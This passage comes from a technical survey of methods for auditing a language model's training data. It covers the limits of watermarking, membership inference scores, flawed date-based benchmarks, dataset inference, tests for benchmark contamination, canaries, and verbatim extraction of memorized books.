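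An owner cannot add a mark to copies that other people have already downloaded. If she releases a marked version later, the mark can identify only derivatives of that version, and anyone who wants an unmarked model can use the old one.

An unmarked public version also makes the marked one easier to attack. Bakshi and colleagues say OpenStamp cannot be used on a model whose original weights are public, because an attacker could subtract them from the marked weights to find the pattern. Merging the marked model with the unmarked one is also an effective way to hide a watermark. In 93% of the settings that Scharff and colleagues compared, this hid the watermark more than a series of merges with fine-tuned models that kept the same share of the marked model in the result.

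Huang, Tong and Chen point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that the same limit applies to detecting distillation with a watermark. A provider that starts watermarking its service today cannot use the watermark to detect student models trained on last year's replies.

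## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer trained a model on one of its articles. The developer has published the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't search the data for the article. An auditor can still measure the probability the model assigns to the article and use it to judge whether the developer trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

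The usual tests need the probability of every token in the text, so a plain chat service is not enough.

### Loss, Min-K% and reference scores

Training adjusts the weights to make the training texts more probable, so a model tends to assign a text a higher probability after training on it. The simplest score is the loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

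Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. A low loss counts as evidence of membership. In an invented example, a model assigns these probabilities to the sentence "The ferry captain kept bees":

| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| captain | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| kept | 0.02 | 3.91 |
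| bees | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

The loss is 21.42/5, or 4.28. Min-K% averages only over S, the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

MinK(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for xₜ in S

Min-K% is based on the idea that a text the model was not trained on usually contains a few very unlikely tokens, and that training on the text makes those tokens more likely. With K set to 40%, S contains "ferry" and "bees", and the score is 7.25. If training raised the probability of "bees" to 0.002, the loss would fall to 4.01 and the Min-K% score to 6.56.

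Neither number is meaningful alone, because a sentence about a beekeeping captain has a high loss in almost any model. As in the palimpsestic test, the auditor can correct for this with a reference model, here one that did not train on the text:

R(x) = L_ref(x) − L(x)

If the reference model's loss on the sentence is 4.40, R is 0.12. R is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the text, divided by the number of tokens. A high value suggests that the text was in the tested model's training data.

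The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses many reference models. The auditor trains some with the text and some without it, and notes how the text's loss varies within each group. She then computes

Λ(x) = p(L(x) | trained with x) / p(L(x) | trained without x)

A Λ of 4 means the suspect model's loss on the text is four times as probable if its developer trained on the text as if it did not. A Λ of 1 means the loss is equally probable either way. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires dozens of models built like the suspect.

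### Why early successes were misleading

To measure how well a score works, researchers need texts they know are members and texts they know are not. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often relied on dates. WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, used Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as members and pages on events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The best published attack detected 43.2% of the members at a 5% false positive rate.

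Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that this result was not evidence of membership inference. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each text, without using any language model, and it detected 94.7% of the members. A rule that looked only at the latest date mentioned in each text detected 52.3%. Their "blind" methods beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks they examined.

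Some of these benchmarks were designed to avoid the problem. One used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline. A blind classifier detected 2.7% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, and the best attack detected 2.5%. When a blind classifier does as well as an attack, the benchmark cannot show that the attack detects anything beyond dates and topics, although it may.

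The other study from 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues), used a fairer comparison. It tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose developers had set aside part of their text collection, the Pile, before training. On a sample of the whole collection, no attack had an AUROC above 0.56, even on the largest model, which has 12 billion weights. Only code from GitHub gave clearly higher values, up to 0.72.

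Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to training for about one pass over a huge collection, which leaves little trace of any single text. They also found no sharp distinction between members and non-members. In the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When they changed a few words in a member, the attacks usually classified it as a non-member.

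Removing overlapping texts can introduce a new bias. If researchers discard only the non-members that resemble training texts, the remaining non-members are unusual, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blind word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 on some splits made this way.

Researchers still report results on the old benchmarks. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun et al., 2026) trained a classifier on a model's attention patterns and reported an AUROC of 0.996 on a version of WikiMIA. The words alone are nearly enough to tell the two groups of texts apart, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish old topics from recent ones. An auditor should disregard any such figure unless the researchers also tested a blind classifier and it did no better than chance.

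### How much reference models can help

The weak results on Pythia could mean that the attacks were poor or that there was little signal to detect. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to one billion weights and attacked them with LiRA (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Each model trained on a random half of a fixed text collection, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

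With 128 reference models and one pass over the data, LiRA's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. LiRA can therefore detect membership in pretraining data, but it makes many mistakes even with resources that no ordinary auditor has.

Errors remained common even among the texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members. For one model, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were non-members, compared with half of the whole collection. LiRA also reclassified many texts from member to non-member when the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise recommends using LiRA to rank texts, not to identify a small set of certain members.

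Training on the same data repeatedly made detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same data, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. In another experiment, two passes over half of the data gave 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. However, the second pass did not significantly improve detection at low false positive rates, which matter most when accusing someone of training on a text.

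### Controlled tests on models with published data

The 2026 studies used models with published training data, so researchers could check membership instead of guessing. They removed the differences between members and non-members in three ways.

Wang and colleagues chose members and non-members by their order in training. Pythia's developers had shuffled their texts, so the texts from before a given training step do not differ systematically from those after it. Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint from shortly before the end of the first pass and used the earlier texts, each of which had appeared once, as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which confirms that the groups were alike.

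The six attacks tested did no better, with AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of the members, where guessing would detect 1%. The 2.5% came from the smallest model, and no attack detected more than 1.6% on any larger model. The experiment did not include LiRA, which would have required training many more models.

#### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the training data for OLMo 2. The benchmark covers pretraining, "mid-training" (a shorter stage of further training on selected data), and the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The researchers looked for texts outside the training data ("non-members") from the same sources as the texts in it ("members"). They rejected any candidate non-member in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences appeared in the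 training data. They then chose members that matched the non-members in vocabulary and length and, where the data allowed, in date.

Quality was harder to match because OLMo's developers had filtered some sources by a quality score, so rejected texts were worse on average. The researchers therefore took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. A blind classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50, and no domain differed from that by more than 0.02.

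Eighteen attacks were tested on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Two tied for the highest average AUROC, 0.68. One of these was also among the simplest, dividing a text's loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. For some subsets, this table shows how often members appeared in training and the average AUROC of the eight most effective attacks.

| Subset | Average copies | AUROC |
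|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Example conversations (WildChat) | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K in reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Competition mathematics in reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.74 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data affects detectability more than repetition does, and that curated mathematics problems are unusually detectable. Web pages with nine copies were hard to detect, while some mathematics problems with fewer than two copies were easy. However, the count for GSM8K in reinforcement learning may be too low, because mid-training also included GSM8K and the model may have trained on the same problems then.

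If the scores of members and non-members followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.68 would correspond to detecting only about 16% of members at a 5% false positive rate and 5% at a 1% rate. The benchmark has only 113 to 1,040 non-members in each domain, too few to measure detection precisely at a 1% false positive rate, and the researchers used 5%.

In another version, the members were a random sample and no longer matched the non-members. On the mathematics web pages, this raised the AUROC of the plain loss score by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression-based score by 0.31. A poorly matched comparison can therefore make a score look much better or worse than it is, and the auditor can't predict which.

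#### The exposure study of OLMo 2

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) went further by putting texts into the training data. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with the official recipe and data order. The only planned change was to replace 0.135% of the tokens with chosen documents, most of them scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange.

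The researchers arranged the documents in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty for the model before training. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The control was the developers' own released model, trained with the same random seed but without the inserted documents. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the researchers inserted one document once, after searching the earlier training data for overlapping passages.

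Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable, relative to those in its partner document. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But an auditor with one document has no partner for it, and has to compare it with other documents whose scores vary for many reasons. Using the control as the reference model, the researchers got an AUROC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting the score for how much it varied from token to token raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

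*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026), a position paper, argues that accuracy and AUROC make attacks look more reliable than they are, because they reflect average performance and not the few confident decisions that matter in practice. The gap between 0.767 and 3.8% illustrates this. The paper reviews other studies and reports no detection rates of its own. Its main point is sound, but it also lists true and false positive rates among the inadequate measures, even though the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate exposes the problem. It also wrongly says that the random split by Hayes and colleagues was made after training.

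No real auditor would have a reference as good as the control, so Banaei and colleagues tried others. With no reference, the best score had an AUROC of 0.566, and no score detected more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Using the published checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference raised the AUROC only to 0.603. A model trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745, close to the control's result. But building such a reference requires the developer's recipe and data, and an auditor who had the data could usually search it for the text directly.

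More copies made individual documents much easier to detect. These figures are for scientific papers, with the control as the reference:

| Copies in training | Increase in log-probability per token | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for two or more copies are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. They also seem to conflict with OLMo-Detect, where nine copies of a web page left little trace. This is probably because the OLMo-Detect attacks had no comparable reference model and the web pages were part of a pretraining run of about four trillion tokens, whereas the repeated papers in the exposure study all appeared within the last 50 billion tokens of training.

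Detection also depended on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the researchers detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts at a 1% false positive rate but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers. The average effect of training was similar for both, but the papers' scores varied more.

#### Texts that look like members

In the exposure study, training on scientific papers also raised the probability of similar papers that the researchers had never inserted. Their log-probability per token rose by 0.042, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. This effect is a likely cause of false accusations, because an auditor who compared a suspected paper with Wikipedia pages could mistake training on similar papers for training on that one. The comparison texts must come from the same source as the suspected paper and cover similar subjects.

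The format of the text can mislead in the same way. In one group, the inserted papers were LaTeX source code, while their partners were text extracted from PDFs. The control separated the two with an AUROC of 0.84, although it had trained on neither. When the researchers scored the inserted papers as PDF text instead, the effect of training was only about a third as large. An auditor should therefore try to obtain the text in the format the developer probably used.

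Later training weakened the traces but did not remove them. For documents inserted near the start of mid-training, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end of that stage. The researchers then gave both models the full official assistant training, which preserved 89% of the average effect measured at the end of mid-training. The AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. That comparison used a control with identical assistant training, which an auditor would not normally have.

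### Fine-tuning data

Membership inference works better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. A developer may fine-tune a model on a few thousand texts and train on each several times, so each text influences the weights more than a text in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens does. The auditor may also have a good reference model, because the base model is the suspect model before fine-tuning. If the developer has not named the base model, the auditor can look for it by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of candidate models.

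Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts for three passes. This lowered the model's average loss per token by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on 10,000 texts from the same source that were not used in the fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the general style and subject, and would mislead an auditor who had no comparable unused texts.

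A few common technical terms also became far more probable in both groups, and any one of them can dominate a text's average. To limit this, the researchers slid a short window along the text and recorded whether the fine-tuned model's total loss in each window was lower than the base model's. The score is the share of windows where it was lower, averaged over several window lengths, so an extreme token can affect only the few windows that contain it. Across 11 datasets, this method detected 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier method.

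In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to make the comparison using both models' predictions for each token. They fine-tuned ten models on three text collections to produce the training examples, so they knew which texts were in the fine-tuning data. They then tested the classifier on seven other models and four other datasets.

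| Method | Uses the base model | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No | 0.622 | 3.6% |
| Difference in average loss | Yes | 0.760 | 5.6% |
| Changes at tokens the model predicts wrongly | Yes | 0.887 | 23.0% |
| Trained classifier | Yes | 0.908 | 37.5% |

Having the base model is a large advantage only if the auditor compares the two models token by token. Using the difference in average loss raised the AUROC considerably, but it raised the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate by only two percentage points. Ilić and colleagues scrambled parts of the classifier's input, and its performance fell most when they scrambled the comparisons between the two models. The classifier also worked on three models with quite different architectures, detecting between 40% and 59% of members at the same false positive rate.

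These results do not carry over to a base model's pretraining data, because there is usually no earlier model to compare with. Even an earlier checkpoint may help little, as in the exposure study, because the model learned so much else afterward.

Comparing the suspect model with its base model also helps establish which developer trained on a text. A low loss alone could come from the training of any ancestor. If the text is much more probable under the suspect than under its immediate parent, and comparable texts are not, the suspect's developer is more likely to have used it. If the auditor only has a more distant ancestor, any developer after that ancestor could have used the text.

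### What one score allows an auditor to say

An auditor first needs scores for comparable texts that were not in the training data. For a newspaper article, suitable texts would be unpublished articles from the same newspaper and period. Articles published after the model's release are easier to find, but using them repeats the flaw in WikiMIA. The auditor should choose the score, the reference model and the threshold before looking at the suspected article.

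Suppose the article then scores higher than 99% of the comparison texts. How much this proves depends on how often real members score that high. In the exposure study, 3.8% of the documents included once did so with a single threshold, compared with 1% of non-members. A member was 3.8 times as likely to score above the threshold, so such a score would raise a 50% probability of membership to about 79%. That justifies further investigation but not an accusation, and the starting probability is often much lower than 50%.

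For fine-tuning data, the classifier's 37.5% detection rate means the same result is 37.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. This is substantial evidence if the auditor knows the base model and her case resembles the ones in the test. In either situation, she can report that the model assigns the article an unusually high probability for a text of its kind. She should add that the cause may be training on the article, a near-copy or long quotations from it. She cannot conclude that the model can reproduce the article, because Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the members that LiRA had correctly ranked highest. Combined scores from many articles can support a much stronger conclusion.

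A score below the threshold is almost no evidence that a text was absent from the training data. In the exposure study, 96.2% of the members and 99% of the non-members scored below it, so such a score lowers the odds of membership by only about 3%.

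## Proving that a whole dataset was used

A publisher usually wants to know whether a developer trained on its archive, which is easier to establish than whether the developer trained on one particular article. If the developer used the archive, thousands of articles should each show a faint effect, and an auditor can add these effects up. She may then reach a firm conclusion about the archive even if she cannot tell whether any single article was in the training data.

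### How weak signals add up

In the exposure study of OLMo 2 by Banaei and colleagues, the inserted document's log-probability per token rose by 0.0221 more than its partner's on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 from pair to pair. The standard error of an average over *n* pairs is 0.0309/√*n*:

| Pairs | Standard error | Average effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0309 | 0.7 |
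| 13 | 0.0086 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 22.6 |

With the study's control model as the reference, a test with a 5% false positive rate needs 13 pairs to detect the training 80% of the time. It needs 14 pairs if the reference is a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if the reference is the published checkpoint from before mid-training.

Averaging reduces only the errors that vary from text to text. If all the suspected texts differ from the comparison texts in the same way, adding more texts shrinks the standard error but not the difference, so a false conclusion looks more certain. Banaei and colleagues tested sets of 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, with unused Stack Exchange posts as the comparison texts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

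The developer may also have used only part of the dataset. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many texts a test needs for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false positive rate:

m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

Here α is the share of the dataset that the developer used, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of used and unused texts, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5, the auditor needs about 25 texts when the developer used the whole dataset, but about 2,500 when the developer used a tenth of it. A negative result from a few hundred texts would therefore be weak evidence against partial use. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine settings where the researchers checked it, and simulating the planned test worked better.

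### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, combine many membership scores into one test. The owner supplies a suspect set of published texts and a held-out set of comparable texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. She splits each set into two halves, A and B.
2. She computes 52 membership scores, including loss and Min-K%, for every text in the A halves.
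3. She trains a linear model to tell suspect texts from held-out texts by these scores. This step is necessary because different scores work for different kinds of text.
4. She applies the linear model to the B halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the suspect set. The p-value is valid only if a model trained on neither the suspect set nor the held-out set would score them alike. The two sets must therefore come from the same distribution, and the held-out texts must have stayed private.

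Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, using 1,000 used and 1,000 unused texts from each of the Pile's 20 subsets. For the largest model, the p-value was below 0.1 on every subset, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two sets of unused texts, the p-value was always above 0.1. This threshold is stricter than 0.1 on a single test, because the researchers repeated the test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). Ten p-values of 0.1 would give 0.65, and each would have to be about 0.01 for the combined value to reach 0.1.

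Outside such experiments, a suitable held-out set is hard to find. Public benchmarks come with separate training and test questions, so *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) used the training questions as the suspect set and the test questions as the held-out set. Dataset inference correctly flagged GSM8K in three sizes of OLMo 2, but it also flagged MMLU and DROP, whose training questions were not in OLMo 2's training data, probably because the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. Across 25 models and three detection methods, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

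A blind classifier can reveal many differences between the two sets before the auditor queries the model, but according to *Excess Separability* (2026), only random assignment guarantees that the sets are comparable.

If no held-out texts exist, the auditor can generate some. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small model on part of the suspect set and uses it to write new endings for other passages. Real and synthetic endings differ in style, so the auditor trains one classifier to tell them apart from the text alone and another from the text plus membership scores, and counts only the improvement from adding the scores as evidence.

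This correction needs a good generator. Zarzecki and colleagues found that with 2,000 texts per set, the text-only classifier could already separate real from synthetic endings with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the test was right in 12 of 32 cases. When the generators were trained on nearly all of each subset, the AUROC fell to 0.51 to 0.57, and the test was right in 23 cases. An owner with a small archive therefore cannot rely on synthetic text.

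### The missing untrained model

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot prove what data a model was trained on. To measure a test's false positive rate for a particular text, an auditor would need models trained exactly like the suspect model but without that text. Auditors usually don't know the full training data or the recipe, and could not afford to train such models if they did.

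Auditors estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on other texts and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate can be very different from the true rate. Suppose the test flags texts with very low loss. Half of all models that never trained on a certain text would still assign it a very low loss, but none would do so for the comparison texts. The false positive rate for that text is 50%, but the estimate is 0%.

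Unpublished drafts do not solve the problem either. Final versions tend to be better written than drafts, and publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine J.K. Rowling picking her hero's name at random, so the book was equally likely to be about Harry Potter or Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the book would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter.

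Luck in training may matter less than this argument suggests. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 models trained on the same data in different orders. On documents in neither model's training data, the difference in log-probability per token had a standard deviation of 0.0075, far below the 0.0309 for the effect of insertion. Both models started mid-training from the same checkpoint, so fully separate runs might differ more. This result weakens the objection about unlucky models but not the one about Harry Potter, because in the same study, training on related papers also made unused papers more probable.

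Another reply is to prove a weaker claim. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of wrong identifications in a whole list of texts, instead of the error for each text. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who names 100 texts should expect about five to be wrong. Even this standard can be too strict for texts that appeared only once in training. When Banaei and colleagues applied a similar rule to their main score, they could not identify any of the training texts, even when these made up half of the candidates.

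Zhang and colleagues describe ways around the problem they raise. If the owner chose something at random before the developer collected the data, she can calculate the false positive rate from that choice and does not need a model trained without her data. They recommend inserting random strings, watermarking text and extracting long passages from the model. The random choice can also be the order of the items in the dataset.

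### The order of a benchmark's items

A benchmark is contaminated if a developer trained a model on its test questions, which can make the model's score misleadingly high. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions to detect contamination. A model trained on the published file should assign the questions a higher total probability in the published order than in most other orders.

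The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. The auditor shuffles the questions *m* times and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher probability) / (m + 1)

This is the same calculation as in the test with reordered copies of a model's weights, so the number of shuffles again limits how small the p-value can be. The researchers therefore also split the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version can give much smaller p-values, but they are only approximately valid.

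To test it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens, including between one and 100 copies of each of ten test sets. Most of the sets had about 1,000 questions. The p-values were close to zero for every set with ten or more copies (about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for one of them), and the test sometimes detected a set with only two copies. In four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

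In this experiment, the researchers had shuffled the test sets themselves, so exchangeability was certain. Many published benchmarks, however, have a meaningful order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reported contamination in three instruction-tuned models at the 0.001 level, for datasets including XQUAD. XQUAD has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, a model that was never trained on the dataset could still assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because each repeated passage is easy to predict. A result like this is convincing only if the auditor knows how the makers ordered the file. Benchmark makers could remove this doubt by shuffling their questions before release and documenting that they did so.

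Testing many models and benchmarks requires more shuffles. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested 27 combinations and divided its threshold of 0.01 by 27, giving 0.00037. Reaching that threshold requires at least 2,699 shuffles, and the researchers used 10,000.

A negative result is weak evidence that a dataset was not used, because a developer who shuffled the questions before training would leave no trace of the published order. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied the block version to eight models and AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and found nothing significant after correcting for multiple tests. Some of the models may still have trained on AdvBench in another order, or too few times for the test to detect.

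### Random canaries

A canary is a random string that an owner hides in her texts so that she can check for it in a model. Suppose she generates 1,000 strings in the same format and draws one at random. She publishes it in her articles, in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display, and keeps the other 999 secret. To test a suspect model, she computes its loss on all 1,000 strings. The p-value is 1/1,000 (0.001) if the published string has the lowest loss and 20/1,000 (0.02) if it has the 20th lowest.

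The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the published string. The p-value is valid if the owner drew the string uniformly at random and her choice could not have influenced the model in any other way. If she decides in advance to accuse the developer when the string ranks among the top *k* of *N*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

This holds however strange the model is. It may have a very low loss on one of the strings for reasons unrelated to training, but the owner had only a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing that string. The Harry Potter problem is also unlikely, because nobody writes about a meaningless hidden string. But someone could copy the article with the string in it, so a positive result does not show that the developer took the text from the owner's site.

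As with planted fingerprints, the owner should publish a hash of the full list and her choice before the model's release, so that she cannot claim afterwards to have chosen whichever string ranks best. Several independent canaries make the evidence stronger. If two canaries each rank in the top ten of 1,000, the probability of that result under the null hypothesis is 0.01², or 0.0001.

The main weakness of planting strings in a dataset is that a model may learn too little about a string it rarely encounters. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* by inserting artificial sequences into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length sequences repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUROC of 0.75. Few authors could hide that much text, and a developer who removes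 duplicates might delete it.

Canaries cannot help with texts that are already public, but some of those texts already contain random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in code and online discussions. For each real string, they generate 127 new ones in the same format and rank all 128 by how strongly their membership scores suggest that the model was trained on them. If the model was not trained on the texts, the real string is equally likely to take any rank.

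Experiments on three Pythia models and one OLMo model used sets of 100 real strings. The p-value was at most 0.0031 for every dataset the models had trained on and at least 0.066 for every unused one. The generated strings had to match the real ones exactly, since even using the wrong letter case could cause false positives.

The method has a big advantage over canaries because it can be applied to existing models. Its weakness is that many hashes and cryptocurrency addresses appear on more than one website, which a secret canary does not. A low p-value therefore shows that the model trained on some of these strings, but not necessarily on the dataset in dispute. An auditor should first search the web for each string and keep only those that appear nowhere else.

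### Extracting long passages

If a model can reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. The null hypothesis is that it trained on neither. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts the auditor tried, divided by the number of plausible continuations. This assumes that a model that never trained on the passage would be about equally likely to produce each of those continuations.

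Ordinary prose has an enormous number of plausible continuations, though nobody can count them exactly. Even with two equally good choices for each token, a passage of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ possible versions. An auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have a false positive rate of about 10⁻¹². The estimate fails for predictable text such as "1 2 3 4", which any model can continue, and for passages that were in the prompt, which a model can repeat. When testing a chat service, the auditor should also turn off web search, or the service may copy the passage from a page it has retrieved.

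A summary is much weaker evidence than a verbatim passage. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

Even verbatim output does not identify the document the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found training texts that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model could still complete some of the removed texts, often because near-copies or fragments remained in other documents. An auditor testing for a much-quoted book should therefore choose passages that rarely appear elsewhere.

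Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of various books they could extract from models with public weights, in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above 50%, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token.

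By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for the older Llama 65B. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. The researchers later got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce almost all of the Harry Potter book from its opening words. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Extraction can therefore give very strong evidence that a famous book was in the training data, but a failure to extract an obscure book does not show that the developer left it out.

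The Munich Regional Court accepted similar reasoning on November 11, 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had largely reproduced in response to simple requests. The court compared these outputs with the originals and ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying under copyright law.

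The parties mainly disputed whether a model can contain a copy of a text and who is responsible for its outputs, not whether OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The ruling, which was not final when the court issued it, therefore leaves open how a court would treat a p-value from dataset inference or a canary if a developer denied using the data.

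## Inferring unknown training data from weights and tokenizers

An auditor can test for a particular text or dataset only if she already suspects that the developer used it. Often she has no candidate and wants to know what a model learned. If she has the weights of both the model and its parent, she can look for clues in the differences between them. Comparing the weights can often identify the subject of a narrow fine-tune, but it doesn't recover the texts the developer used.

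### Confirming the parent

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the wrong parent is meaningless, and the mistake is easy to make. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the main released version of its base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so the two do not share a random start. The real parent appears to be a mid-training checkpoint, which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model. The developers published this checkpoint only as a branch, a separate line of versions in the same repository. Altaf did not confirm with the developers the reason for the mismatch.

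An auditor should therefore compare a suspect model with every published branch. Long further training can lower the cosine similarity even between a model and its real parent. For Qwen's code and mathematics models, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.60.

The difference between the two unrelated OLMo models still looked like a fine-tuning update. Altaf described each difference by its stable rank, calculated from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with the largest first:

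stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9, or about 1.3, because one value is much larger than the others. Altaf then divided the stable rank by the maximum possible rank. The unrelated pair scored 0.077 and the real update scored 0.080.

To interpret such numbers, Altaf recommends comparing them with a noise baseline, the same measure computed on a random matrix of the same shape. The stable rank of an *m* by *n* noise matrix is about mn/(√m + √n)². For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this is 1,024, or a quarter of the maximum. For the OLMo matrices, the average was 0.336 of the maximum.

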